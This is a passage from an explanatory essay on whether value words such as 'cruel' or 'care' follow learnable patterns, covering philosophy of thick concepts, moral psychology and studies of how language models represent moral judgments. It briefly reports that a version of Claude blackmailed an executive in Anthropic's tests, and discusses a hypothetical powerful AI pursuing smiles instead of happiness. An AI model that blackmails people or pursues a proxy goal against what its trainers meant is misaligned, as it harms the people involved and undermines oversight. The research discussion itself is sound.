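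Little's forgotten party invitation is a harder test. It involves no instrument, pain, mockery, wish to hurt, consent or benefit, so it scores 0 on every row. With the same weights, it is 3 units from the bully, 4 from the torturer, 5 from the friend and 6 from the dentist, so it falls on the cruel side. But any forgotten invitation would get the same scores, including one that nobody minded. To exclude such cases, we would need to know how much the person was hurt and whether the host should have remembered.

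A defender of shapelessness can object that "should have" is itself a value term. Consent raises the same problem, because a patient who signs a form under threat hasn't really consented, and deciding how much pressure is too much looks like a moral judgment. So does deciding what does a person good. We may have separated the dentist from the torturer only by including value words among the features. For the dentist, we can avoid this by saying that the patient has toothache, wants it to stop and came in freely. According to the strong shapelessness thesis, we couldn't do the same for every case of cruelty.

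### Moral prototypes and small networks

The philosopher Paul Churchland argued in the 1990s that people learn morality as a set of prototypes. On his view, a child gradually learns to recognise a lie, a betrayal or an act of kindness in the same way as they learn to recognise faces. The knowledge is in the connections between brain cells, which adjust with experience until similar situations produce similar patterns of activity. A morally wise person has a richer set of prototypes than other people, but not necessarily better principles.

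Churchland used prototypes to explain moral disagreement. Opponents of abortion see an early fetus as a tiny and defenceless person, while supporters may see it as a growth that is not yet a person. Both sides have both prototypes but apply different ones to the fetus. To persuade someone, we draw attention to the features that make the case resemble our preferred prototype and away from the features that don't.

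This is a good description of many arguments, but it leaves open which prototype is the right one to apply. Andy Clark, another philosopher sympathetic to neural networks, objected that Churchland had neglected the role of language. People with different prototypes have to live together, and they use stated principles to negotiate and to explain themselves. Clark saw principles as tools for solving moral problems together, even if no individual's judgment depends on them.

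Marcello Guarini tested part of the idea in *Particularism and the Classification and Reclassification of Moral Cases* (2006). He trained small neural networks on short descriptions of one person killing another or allowing them to die, including motives and consequences. Each case came with a verdict of acceptable or unacceptable, but he gave the networks no moral principles. The networks then gave many new cases the verdict Guarini thought correct.

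Dancy had suggested that neural networks might show how moral learning could work without principles, and Guarini's results partly support him. But Guarini concluded that principles were still the best explanation of how people revise their judgments. Someone who notices that they have treated two similar cases differently looks for a relevant difference, and changes one of the verdicts if there isn't one. His classifier could only label cases, and had no way to compare its verdicts for consistency.

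The networks show that a limited number of labelled cases can be enough to predict the verdicts on new ones when someone has already described the cases in suitable terms. This is a weak test of shapelessness, because a description such as "in self-defence" already includes much of the moral judgement by separating a justified killing from many others that look the same. The networks also learned one person's verdicts on a narrow range of cases, so their results could not establish whether there is a pattern in everything that people call wrong.

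### A template for harm

In *The Theory of Dyadic Morality* (2018), the psychologists Chelsea Schein and Kurt Gray argue that people make all moral judgments by comparing acts with a single mental template of harm, in which an intentional agent causes damage to a vulnerable victim. They describe the template as fuzzy, since acts can match it to different degrees. The closer the match, the more immoral the act seems. An adult beating a child fits the template almost perfectly, while cheating on taxes fits less well because the victims are hard to picture.

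The theory accounts for the dentist fairly easily. Dentists act intentionally and their patients are vulnerable, but treatment repairs more than it damages. The theory also explains why an accident seems less wrong than an attack with the same result.

Critics point to wrongs that seem to have no victim. Jonathan Haidt and his colleagues asked people about a family who ate their pet dog after a car had killed it. They had designed the story to exclude harm, but many people still condemned the family. Gray and Schein reply that moral judgments depend on perceived harm, and that people see victims even in such stories. In a 2014 study with Adrian Ward, they found that people were more inclined to see victims in supposedly harmless wrongs when they had to answer quickly, which suggests that the perception is not just an excuse invented afterwards.

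Speed is some evidence that perceiving harm is automatic, but it doesn't show which judgment comes first. Schein and Gray hold that acts which seem harmful come to seem immoral, and also that acts which seem immoral come to seem harmful. If so, a correlation between perceived harm and wrongness is partly guaranteed. To test the theory, researchers need cases where they can measure perceived harm before anyone makes a moral judgment.

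How the template bears on shapelessness depends mainly on whether "harm" is itself a thick term. If harm means physical injury, the template is descriptive but misses insults, betrayal and the case of the pet dog. If harm includes any damage people perceive, the template covers those cases, but an outsider would need to know what a community regards as damage. The template could then accurately describe how insiders think and still be unusable by an outsider.

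### Where values enter ordinary concepts

Values also affect words that seem purely descriptive. Joshua Knobe, Sandeep Prasada and George Newman (2013) studied "dual character concepts", such as "scientist". People tend to agree that someone who runs experiments and analyses data for a living, but has no interest in finding the truth, is a scientist in one sense but in another sense not a scientist at all. They may say the reverse of someone who has never worked in a laboratory but pursues every question with an open mind and careful attention to evidence. People can sensibly ask whether either of them is a "true scientist", but it is hard to see what a "true second cousin" would be.

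Knobe and his colleagues explain this by proposing two ways to belong to the category. A person can have the usual concrete features of scientists or can live up to the values that those features normally serve. A single score can't represent this, because it would place someone who meets only one of these criteria near the boundary, as if they were half a scientist. Representing it takes one score for the features and another for the values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions another possibility, which is that a word like "artist" may have two related senses. It would then express two concepts, each of which could be an ordinary cluster.

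Dual character concepts have a descriptive side and an evaluative side, and someone can meet either one without the other. For example, a person can be an artist by occupation but not by the standards of art. Thick concepts such as cruelty don't allow this separation, so nobody can be cruel in only the descriptive sense.

Adam Bear and Joshua Knobe (2017) found that values affect even judgments of what is normal. They asked different people for the average, ideal or normal amount of various things, such as hours of television watched in a day. The normal amount tended to fall between the average and the ideal. If people thought that the average was four hours and the ideal two, for instance, they might call three hours normal. Barsalou had already found that ideals influence which members of a category seem best, and Bear and Knobe found a similar influence on a word that seems purely statistical.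 Someone who learned "normal" only by averaging examples would set it too high for television and too low for exercise.

Researchers have asked whether the evaluation in a thick term is part of the word's meaning or only something people usually convey by using it. Väyrynen leaves open the second possibility. Someone who sees nothing wrong with overt sexual displays will avoid the word "lewd", so people who use it reveal their disapproval, even if disapproval is not part of its meaning.

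Linguists test such questions by trying to cancel the information without contradiction. "Some of the guests left" suggests that others stayed, but we can add "in fact, they all did". Saying that Ann is a widow but has never been married is a contradiction. Pascale Willemsen notes in the Brains Blog's *Cognitive Science of Philosophy Symposium* that philosophers had argued about thick terms from their own sense of what sounds contradictory, without testing anyone else's. For *Separating the evaluative from the descriptive*, she and Reuter therefore asked ordinary speakers about statements like "what Tom did was cruel, but I don't mean that it was in any way bad".

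People found such statements nearly as contradictory as denying part of a word's meaning. This favours the view that the evaluation belongs to the meaning, although neither view fits the results perfectly. Willemsen and Reuter (2020), in *Separability and the Effect of Valence*, also found that praise is easier to cancel than blame. It is easier to call someone courageous and deny that this is a compliment than to call someone cruel and deny that this is a criticism. We would not expect this difference if evaluation were part of the meaning of all thick terms in the same way. It may have more to do with manners, because people can't easily take back something harsh they have said about others.

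The results don't show whether cruel acts share a descriptive pattern. Even if condemnation is part of the meaning of "cruel", an outsider might still be able to learn to pick out cruel acts by intention, suffering and consent. That outsider would use the word for the right acts, but would see nothing odd in calling one of them cruel and not at all bad.

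## Can a machine grasp value words by learning such patterns?

Someone who could pick out cruel acts but saw nothing bad in them would have learned only part of what "cruel" means. People who have mastered the word apply it much as others do, extend it to unfamiliar cases and can give reasons for using it. They are also usually less willing to do something once they see that it would be cruel. A machine might do one of these things without the others. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, draw a related distinction between what an AI system is observed to do and the capacities people attribute to it on that basis.

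### Pointing instead of defining

Kaj Sotala's 2015 paper *Concept learning for safe autonomous AI* proposed a way to give a machine concepts that nobody can define, such as well-being and rights. Sotala, then a research associate at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, reviewed evidence that the brain forms its concepts by a fairly small set of rules. He suggested that a machine with similar rules might learn similar concepts.

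When Sotala announced the work in a post called *My new paper*, one reader was puzzled that he wanted to specify concepts he had just called impossible to define. Another reader answered that we can teach someone about the moon by describing it precisely, or by pointing at it and saying "that thing". Sotala said this was roughly what he meant. A definition would give the machine necessary and sufficient conditions, while specifying a concept could mean building a machine that can learn it.

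Pointing at the moon shows what we mean because almost everyone sees it as one object. *Concept Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) recounts Quine's story of a linguist who hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" while pointing towards a rabbit. The gesture fits "rabbit", but it also fits "undetached rabbit part". Examples of well-being leave more realistic alternatives open, such as pleasure, health or getting what one wants. Sotala's machine would choose the same meaning as we do only if it already grouped cases as we do.

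Sotala doubted that machines would automatically learn the same concepts as people. One argument that they would is that a given task and body of data may have a single best way of organising the data, which people and machines would both find. In the discussion below his post *Concept Safety* (2015), Sotala pointed out that this argument also assumes that the same organisation is best for both brain cells and digital computers, and that evolution has brought the brain close to it. He thought the first assumption was probably untrue if taken literally. He said the second depends on the subject. People combine sight and touch almost as well as is statistically possible, but he expected their way of representing abstract mathematics to be far from the best. Similarly, people's concept of well-being may be closer to the best than their concept of rights, since people have always looked after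 children, while legal rights are recent.

Sotala also came to think that concepts depend on a person's goals. For example, sailors using traditional Polynesian navigation imagine a third island, besides the one they left and the one they are heading for, and track its position against the stars. Some anthropologists, who thought in terms of maps, assumed the third island was an emergency refuge, but sometimes it doesn't exist.

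*Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) uses this idea to define a human value as a concept that groups together situations in which we have received rewards, and that carries a good or bad feeling. Its evidence includes a program from the AI company DeepMind that learned to play Atari games. In Space Invaders, the program represented positions as similar if they offered similar prospects of scoring, even if they looked different on screen, and as less similar if they looked alike but offered different prospects.

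If the account is right, a machine that pursues different rewards from ours may group situations differently. A language model, for example, is first trained to predict text, and that task doesn't reward it for anyone's well-being. But it can't predict what people will write about cruelty unless it tracks which acts they call cruel. So the training rewards it for learning how we group these acts, but not for caring about them.

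Sotala's account also suggests why cruel acts might look so unlike each other. He quotes two psychologists who observe that the death of a parent and the birth of a child can both cause sadness if the person sees each as a loss. The two events need not share any physical features. If cruelty works like this, a learner would have to represent how people interpret an act as well as the act itself.

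### Natural abstractions

The researcher John Wentworth is more optimistic that different minds will arrive at the same concepts, an idea he calls the natural abstraction hypothesis. He defines an abstraction as a short summary of a complicated system that keeps the information relevant to things far away. A gear contains an enormous number of atoms, but we only need to know the angle it has turned to predict what the rest of the gearbox will do. In a box of bouncing balls, collisions soon scramble all information about where each ball started, but they leave the total energy and the number of balls unchanged.

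*Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021) divides the hypothesis into three claims: that most physical systems allow such short summaries, that these summaries are the concepts people use in everyday life, and that many different kinds of learner will find roughly the same ones. The post proposes testing the claims with simulated worlds but reports no results.

Language models provide only weak evidence for the third claim. Shani and colleagues found that models' clusters overlap considerably with human categories of everyday objects. But the models learned from text written by people who already had those categories, so they may have copied our concepts rather than discovered them.

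Wentworth accepts that a creature's values affect which concepts it uses. An alien with no interest in the Earth's surface would have no concept of a tree. But he thinks the stock of possible concepts is fixed, and values affect only which ones a creature picks. He compares this to a picture of six groups of dots, which one program might divide into six clusters and another into two or three. The results differ, but there are only a few sensible ways to divide the dots. On this view, Polynesian and Western sailors have picked different concepts from the same stock.

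Even if Wentworth is right, a machine might not share our value concepts. He has given a probability of at least 85% that the things people care about are natural abstractions, but he doubts that human values themselves are, mainly because they vary between cultures. A machine could therefore share our concepts of a person, pain and consent without sharing our concept of cruelty. In the example of the dentist and the torturer, this machine would have the right features but would still need to learn from us how much weight to give each one.

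### Juice, coffee and fairness

Rane and colleagues argue that an AI system has to share our concepts before it can share our values, which is the goal of "value alignment". Young children who watch someone pour the same amount of juice into a short, wide glass and a tall, thin one will say the tall glass has more. A child and an adult may both want to divide the juice fairly and still disagree about what is fair, because the child doesn't yet have the adult's concept of volume.

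*Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, an earlier paper by Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), shows how a machine that infers what people want by watching what they do could misread their values for a similar reason. In the paper's example, Alice wants a coffee and prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant. She can only reach the bakery through a building that she doesn't know is unlocked, so she goes to the restaurant. A machine that assumes she knows the building is unlocked will conclude that she prefers the restaurant.

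Suppose that when Alice thinks she can reach both places, she has a 95% chance of going to the one she prefers. A machine that gives every explanation the same initial probability observes three trips. On the first, the bakery is on the street, and she goes to the bakery. On the other two, the bakery is in the courtyard, and she goes to the restaurant. The table shows how probable these choices are.

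| | She prefers the bakery | She prefers the restaurant |
|---|---|---|
| She knows about the unlocked building | 0.95 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.002 | 0.05 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.045 |
| She doesn't know, so she has no choice on the last two trips | 0.95 | 0.05 |

A machine that considers only the first row will give a probability of 0.05 that she prefers the bakery. One that thinks both rows equally likely will average each column, which gives 0.476 for the bakery and 0.048 for the restaurant, and the probability that she prefers the bakery rises to 0.91. In general, the machine should work out two things together:

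P(R, T | path) ∝ P(path | R, T) × P(R, T)

Here *R* is what the person wants, *T* is how the person thinks the world works, and the symbol ∝ means "is proportional to".

Rane and colleagues tested both kinds of machine on simulated mazes with hidden shortcuts. When the simulated person didn't know about the shortcuts and couldn't reach their preferred goal without them, the machine that allowed for the person's ignorance was right, while the one that ignored it was confidently wrong. A hundred volunteers who watched the same routes gave answers much closer to the first machine's.

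Alice lacks a fact about a door, so the experiment is better evidence about false beliefs than about missing concepts. Still, the same difficulty arises with value words. Someone who walks past a suffering animal may not care, or may not realise that it is suffering. A machine that can't tell these cases apart will learn the wrong thing about what the person values. The machine also has to start with a list of ways the person might see the situation, which is short for a maze and very long for everyday life.

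### From Delphi to human-like similarity

Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) made an early attempt to teach a machine moral words from examples. In *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, they describe training a language model, Delphi, on 1.7 million judgments about everyday situations, collected from crowd workers. On situations from the same collection that it hadn't seen, Delphi matched people's judgments 92.8% of the time, compared with 60.2% for GPT-3, a leading model of the period.

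Delphi's verdict could change when one detail changed. It labeled killing a bear wrong, killing a bear to save a child okay, and killing a bear to please a child wrong. It also labeled throwing a metal ball dangerous and throwing a meatball rude. Defenders of shapelessness cite reversals like these as evidence that value words follow no descriptive pattern. But Delphi reproduced such reversals from descriptions of the acts alone, which suggests that people's verdicts do follow a descriptive pattern, at least in everyday cases.

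Delphi's score of 92.8% is good evidence that it could apply words such as "wrong" and "rude" as the crowd workers did. It is weaker evidence that Delphi could extend them to unfamiliar kinds of cases, because new examples from the same collection tend to resemble the old ones. The researchers also acknowledge that Delphi was inconsistent and had picked up social biases.

In *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023) asked what helps a machine generalize a value from a few examples. They imagine a household robot that steals some sweets and gets told off. Its owner wants it to conclude that it shouldn't do similar things, without trying each one first. Whether it does depends on what it treats as similar.

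In their simplest case, the robot has learned the values of two acts, *y₀* and *y₁*, and predicts the value of a third:

prediction = g × (y₀ + y₁) / (1 + p)

Here *g* is the similarity between the new act and each old one, and *p* is the similarity between the old ones. Suppose stealing sweets and taking a child's toy each have a value of −10, and the new act is shoplifting. If people would set *g* at 0.6 and *p* at 0.5, the prediction is 0.6 × (−20) / 1.5 = −8. A robot that sets *g* at 0.1 predicts −1.3 and will treat shoplifting as almost harmless. Misjudging *p* by the same amount causes a smaller error. If the robot sets *p* at 0 but gets *g* right, it predicts −12, which is off by 4 rather than 6.7.

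Wynn and colleagues then ran a larger simulation, using written descriptions of acts that people had rated for morality. On each of 1,000 turns, a program chose one of ten acts and learned its score. The programs took their judgments of how similar the acts were from different language models and couldn't change them, so they could learn only which acts were good or bad. The closer a program's similarity judgments were to people's, the faster it learned, the fewer bad acts it chose while learning, and the better it did with acts it hadn't seen. The results were similar for ten kinds of value, including fairness and honesty.

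This is more direct evidence than Delphi's score about extending a value to new acts, though the acts were again of a familiar kind. The comparison between language models is a correlation, and a model with human-like similarity judgments may also be better in other ways. The formula helps with this problem because misjudged similarity is its only source of error.

### Five directions for morality

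In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) looked inside 14 versions of openly available models for traces of moral concepts. They started from moral foundations theory, which holds that people have several distinct moral concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Schein and Gray's rival theory holds that all moral judgment depends on a single template of harm.

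The method resembles the one Anthropic used for emotions. The researchers had about 200 one-sentence scenarios for each foundation, and a similar number that broke only ordinary social norms. They found the direction for care, for example, by subtracting a model's average activity for contrasting scenarios from its average for care scenarios.

As with the emotion stories, this gives a direction even if the model has no concept of care, and the direction will separate the scenarios used to find it. One of the models represents each scenario as a list of 4,096 numbers. Suppose we used 400 lists of random numbers instead and divided them arbitrarily into two groups of 200. The averages of the two groups would differ slightly on each number, and these differences would add up along the line between the averages, putting the groups about √(2 × 4096 / 200) = 6.4 standard deviations apart. The groups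 would look completely separate, but the same direction would not separate new random lists.

Yu and colleagues avoided this problem by testing their directions on Reddit posts that they had not used to find the directions. People had already labelled these posts by foundation. The score is how often a post with a given label lies further along that foundation's direction than a comparison post does. Guessing would give 50%. For models that had not yet had assistant training, the median was 61% for authority, the clearest foundation, and 56% for loyalty, the least clear.

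Even these figures are slightly too high, because the researchers used the same posts to choose the layer of each model where the separation was greatest. In one model, the direction pointed the wrong way in a third of the layers before assistant training, but in only 4% afterwards. The test was demanding, though, because a rambling Reddit post is very different from a one-sentence scenario. The directions contain some information about how people use moral words, but far less than the neat separation of the original scenarios suggests.

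The method also can't show that there are five foundations, since five labels will always produce five directions. Comparing the directions with each other is more informative. Loyalty and authority had nearly the same direction in all 14 models. Sanctity was separate from the others in 12 models, and fairness was closer to authority than to care in 12, although the theory traditionally pairs fairness with care. The foundations therefore seem to form about three groups in these models. Yu and colleagues conclude that their results favor the view that morality has several dimensions over the view that it is based on harm, but in an appendix they warn against treating the arrangement as a test of how people think.

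Finally, they added each direction to the models' activity and gave the models a standard questionnaire about moral concerns. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation, the answers shifted roughly in proportion to the amount added. The directions therefore affect what the models write and aren't just a by-product of reading moral words. But the questionnaire doesn't test whether a model acts on the concerns it endorses.

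### The same judgment with a different "yes"

Most of Yu's models are well behind the current ones. In *Same Judgment, Different Yes*, Huang, Lu and Cai (2026) tested eight newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6.1 sol. They collected 1.1 million replies to questions about up to 105 short stories in English, Chinese, German, Japanese, Korean and French. One question was whether what a character called Finn did was wrong.

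Researchers often score such replies by counting how many begin with "yes". This can mislead because models, like people, tend to favor "yes" or "no" regardless of the question. Suppose a model calls Finn's act wrong in 70% of its replies when asked "Was it wrong?" and in 90% when asked "Was it right?" Its judgment is the average, 80%. Half the difference, (70 − 90)/2 = −10 percentage points, measures its bias, with a negative number meaning that it favors "no". Across all the models and languages, this bias averaged −11 points.

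Replies to negative questions are harder to interpret. An English speaker who doesn't agree can answer "Do you not agree?" with either "yes" or "no", while in Japanese the word for "yes" means that the speaker doesn't agree. A fixed rule for interpreting the first word of a reply contradicted the rest of the reply 31% of the time after negative questions, compared with 3% after plain ones. When the researchers used whole sentences instead, the pattern of judgments was almost the same for both kinds of question. A model that seems to change its moral views between languages may therefore only be using "yes" differently.

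The models' judgments were also fairly stable across languages. The average correlation was 0.88 between the same model's judgments in two languages, and 0.81 between two models' judgments in the same language. Models condemned clear violations in every language tested. This is good evidence that current models apply "wrong" consistently, but it does not show whether they apply it as Korean or German speakers do, because a model that used English speakers' standards everywhere could be equally consistent.

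### Reasons and motives

A machine can label acts correctly without being able to explain why, but current language models can produce explanations. Yu and colleagues cite work by Dillion and colleagues (2025) in which people rated a model's moral justifications and advice at least as highly as a professional ethicist's. They also cite Gabriel Simmons (2022), who found that models tailor their moral justifications to a political identity, and Nunes and colleagues (2024), who found gaps between the principles models accept and their verdicts on particular cases.

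These findings are compatible, since people can also argue impressively for whatever their audience already believes. A convincing explanation shows that a model can identify the considerations people regard as relevant, but the model may have reached its verdict in some other way. We could check by changing the fact given in the explanation. If the explanation for calling an act cruel is that the victim was afraid, the model's verdict should change, or at least weaken, when the victim isn't afraid.

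Understanding a value word is also different from being moved by the value. The version of Claude that blackmailed an executive in Anthropic's tests could presumably have said that blackmail is wrong. If so, its understanding of the word "wrong" didn't reliably determine what it did.

Sotala's theory suggests why learning a value word may affect people and machines differently. If human values are concepts that already carry a good or bad feeling, people usually learn to recognise cruelty and to dislike it at the same time. The link isn't perfect, since some people are knowingly cruel. A language model first learns to predict how people use the word, and its developers then train it to behave well in a separate step. That step may work, but a high score on a test of moral judgment can't show that it has. The relevant evidence is how the model behaves when acting on a value conflicts with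 a goal it is pursuing.

### Smiling faces

A machine may also learn a meaning for a value word that fits every training example but fails badly on new cases. In 2001, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard suggested that intelligent machines could learn to recognise happiness from people's faces, voices and body language, and then aim to produce it. Yudkowsky objected that a very powerful machine trained on pictures of smiling people might fill the galaxy with tiny pictures of smiling faces. The training pictures fit the concept of a smiling face as well as they fit the concept of a happy person.

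| | Is someone happy? | Is there a smile? |
|---|---|---|
| The pictures used in training | Yes | Yes |
| A mourner smiling politely at a guest | No | Yes |
| A happy person with a paralysed face | Yes | No |
| A tiny picture of a smiling face | No | Yes |

We could add mourners and people with paralysis to the training set, but a powerful machine might create situations that nobody had thought to include. Rane and colleagues mention a small-scale example, an image classifier that identified wolves by the snow behind them. It illustrates the problem well but is poor evidence of how often this happens, because the researchers who built the classifier had deliberately chosen pictures with snow.

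Hibbard replied that a machine intelligent enough to be dangerous would recognise happiness better than we do, and that tiny pictures of smiles wouldn't fool it. Language models have made this reply stronger, since any current chatbot can explain that a drawing of a smile isn't happy. The reply answers the worry that a machine would misapply the word "happy", but Yudkowsky was mainly worried about what the machine would aim for. It might know exactly what its trainers meant by "happy" and still pursue smiles, if its training had rewarded smiles.

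Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, has worked on "concept extrapolation", which the AXRP podcast episode *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022) describes as extending an AI's concepts sensibly to different situations. One example is deciding whether a new combination of sausage and bread is a hot dog. Another is extending the concept of mass after learning about special relativity.

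The concept of mass shows why examples of a word's use may not settle how to extend it to new cases. Physicists can extend the everyday concept to rest mass, which is the same at every speed, or to relativistic mass, which grows as an object moves faster. At the speed of an airliner, the two differ by less than one part in a trillion, so no everyday measurement could reveal which one people had meant by "mass". At 60% of the speed of light, relativistic mass is 1/√(1 − 0.6²) = 1.25 times rest mass. Most physicists now use "mass" for rest mass because they find it more convenient, but the older examples didn't require that choice.

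Sotala gives the example of American property law, which traditionally held that a landowner also owned everything above the land, without limit. After the invention of the aeroplane, this rule would have let any landowner sue an airline for trespass. Congress declared the airways public, and in 1946 the Supreme Court upheld the decision. Sotala suggests that people accepted the change because landowners lost little and air travel became possible. A machine that had learned only where people drew the boundary of ownership, and not what ownership was for, would have had no basis for moving it.

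The same approach could help with smiling faces. A learner can consider why people chose these examples, as Xu and Tenenbaum's learners did when they noticed that all three dogs were Dalmatians. People who wanted to teach a machine to draw smiles probably wouldn't have collected photographs from weddings and birthday parties. If two extensions still seem equally reasonable, the machine could ask someone before acting. This depends on the machine detecting that the extensions differ, and on people having an answer. In the case of aeroplanes, people had to work out an answer, and landowners and airlines wanted different ones.

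### Whose usage counts?

The phrase "as people do" leaves out that people disagree about how to apply value words. If two communities draw the line between blunt and rude remarks in different places, a model trained on a mix of their examples will be uncertain about some remarks that members of both communities are sure about.

A model can avoid this mistake by learning each community's usage separately, if its examples show which community they came from. Wynn and colleagues go further and want machines to learn the values of individual users. But learning what each person calls rude doesn't settle how a model should act when people from both communities are in the same conversation. The examples may also be unbalanced. Yu and colleagues note that training mainly on English text can tilt a model towards Western values.

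Kim and Donaldson (2018), in *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence*, object to copying usage at all. They argue that it risks the naturalistic fallacy, here the mistake of inferring what is good from what people value. They prefer to anchor a machine's values in ethical concepts of what is good in itself. That would avoid copying a community's mistakes, but somebody has to choose the concepts, and people also disagree about what is good in itself.

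Jiang and colleagues describe a compromise, taken from the philosopher John Rawls, in which we look for principles that fit people's judgments about particular cases. Sometimes we change a principle to fit the judgments, and sometimes we reject a popular judgment because it conflicts with principles of justice. They see Delphi as half of this compromise, since it learned only from the judgments. Rane and colleagues point out that societies already settle such conflicts without full agreement, through processes such as elections and courts. A developer could use a similar process to decide which usage a model should follow, and the decision would then rest on whether the process was fair as well as on the data.

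Developers already have to make these choices. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave, around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI says that more capable models need judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. It is also exploring ways to teach models why the principles matter, which would be unnecessary if following examples were enough.

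Suppose a woman tells a model that her father has terminal cancer and asks for help keeping the diagnosis from him. Some families regard protecting a dying parent from the news as caring, while others would see it as a betrayal. The model has to recognise that the request involves care, although the case may not resemble its training examples, and decide whose idea of care applies. It also has to weigh care against honesty and the father's right to make his own decisions. A list of typical caring acts would be little help. OpenAI does not rely on the model's judgment alone, and also requires the model to stay within fixed limits and under human oversight. Those precautions matter most if the model has learned a concept of care that differs from ours in cases nobody has tested.
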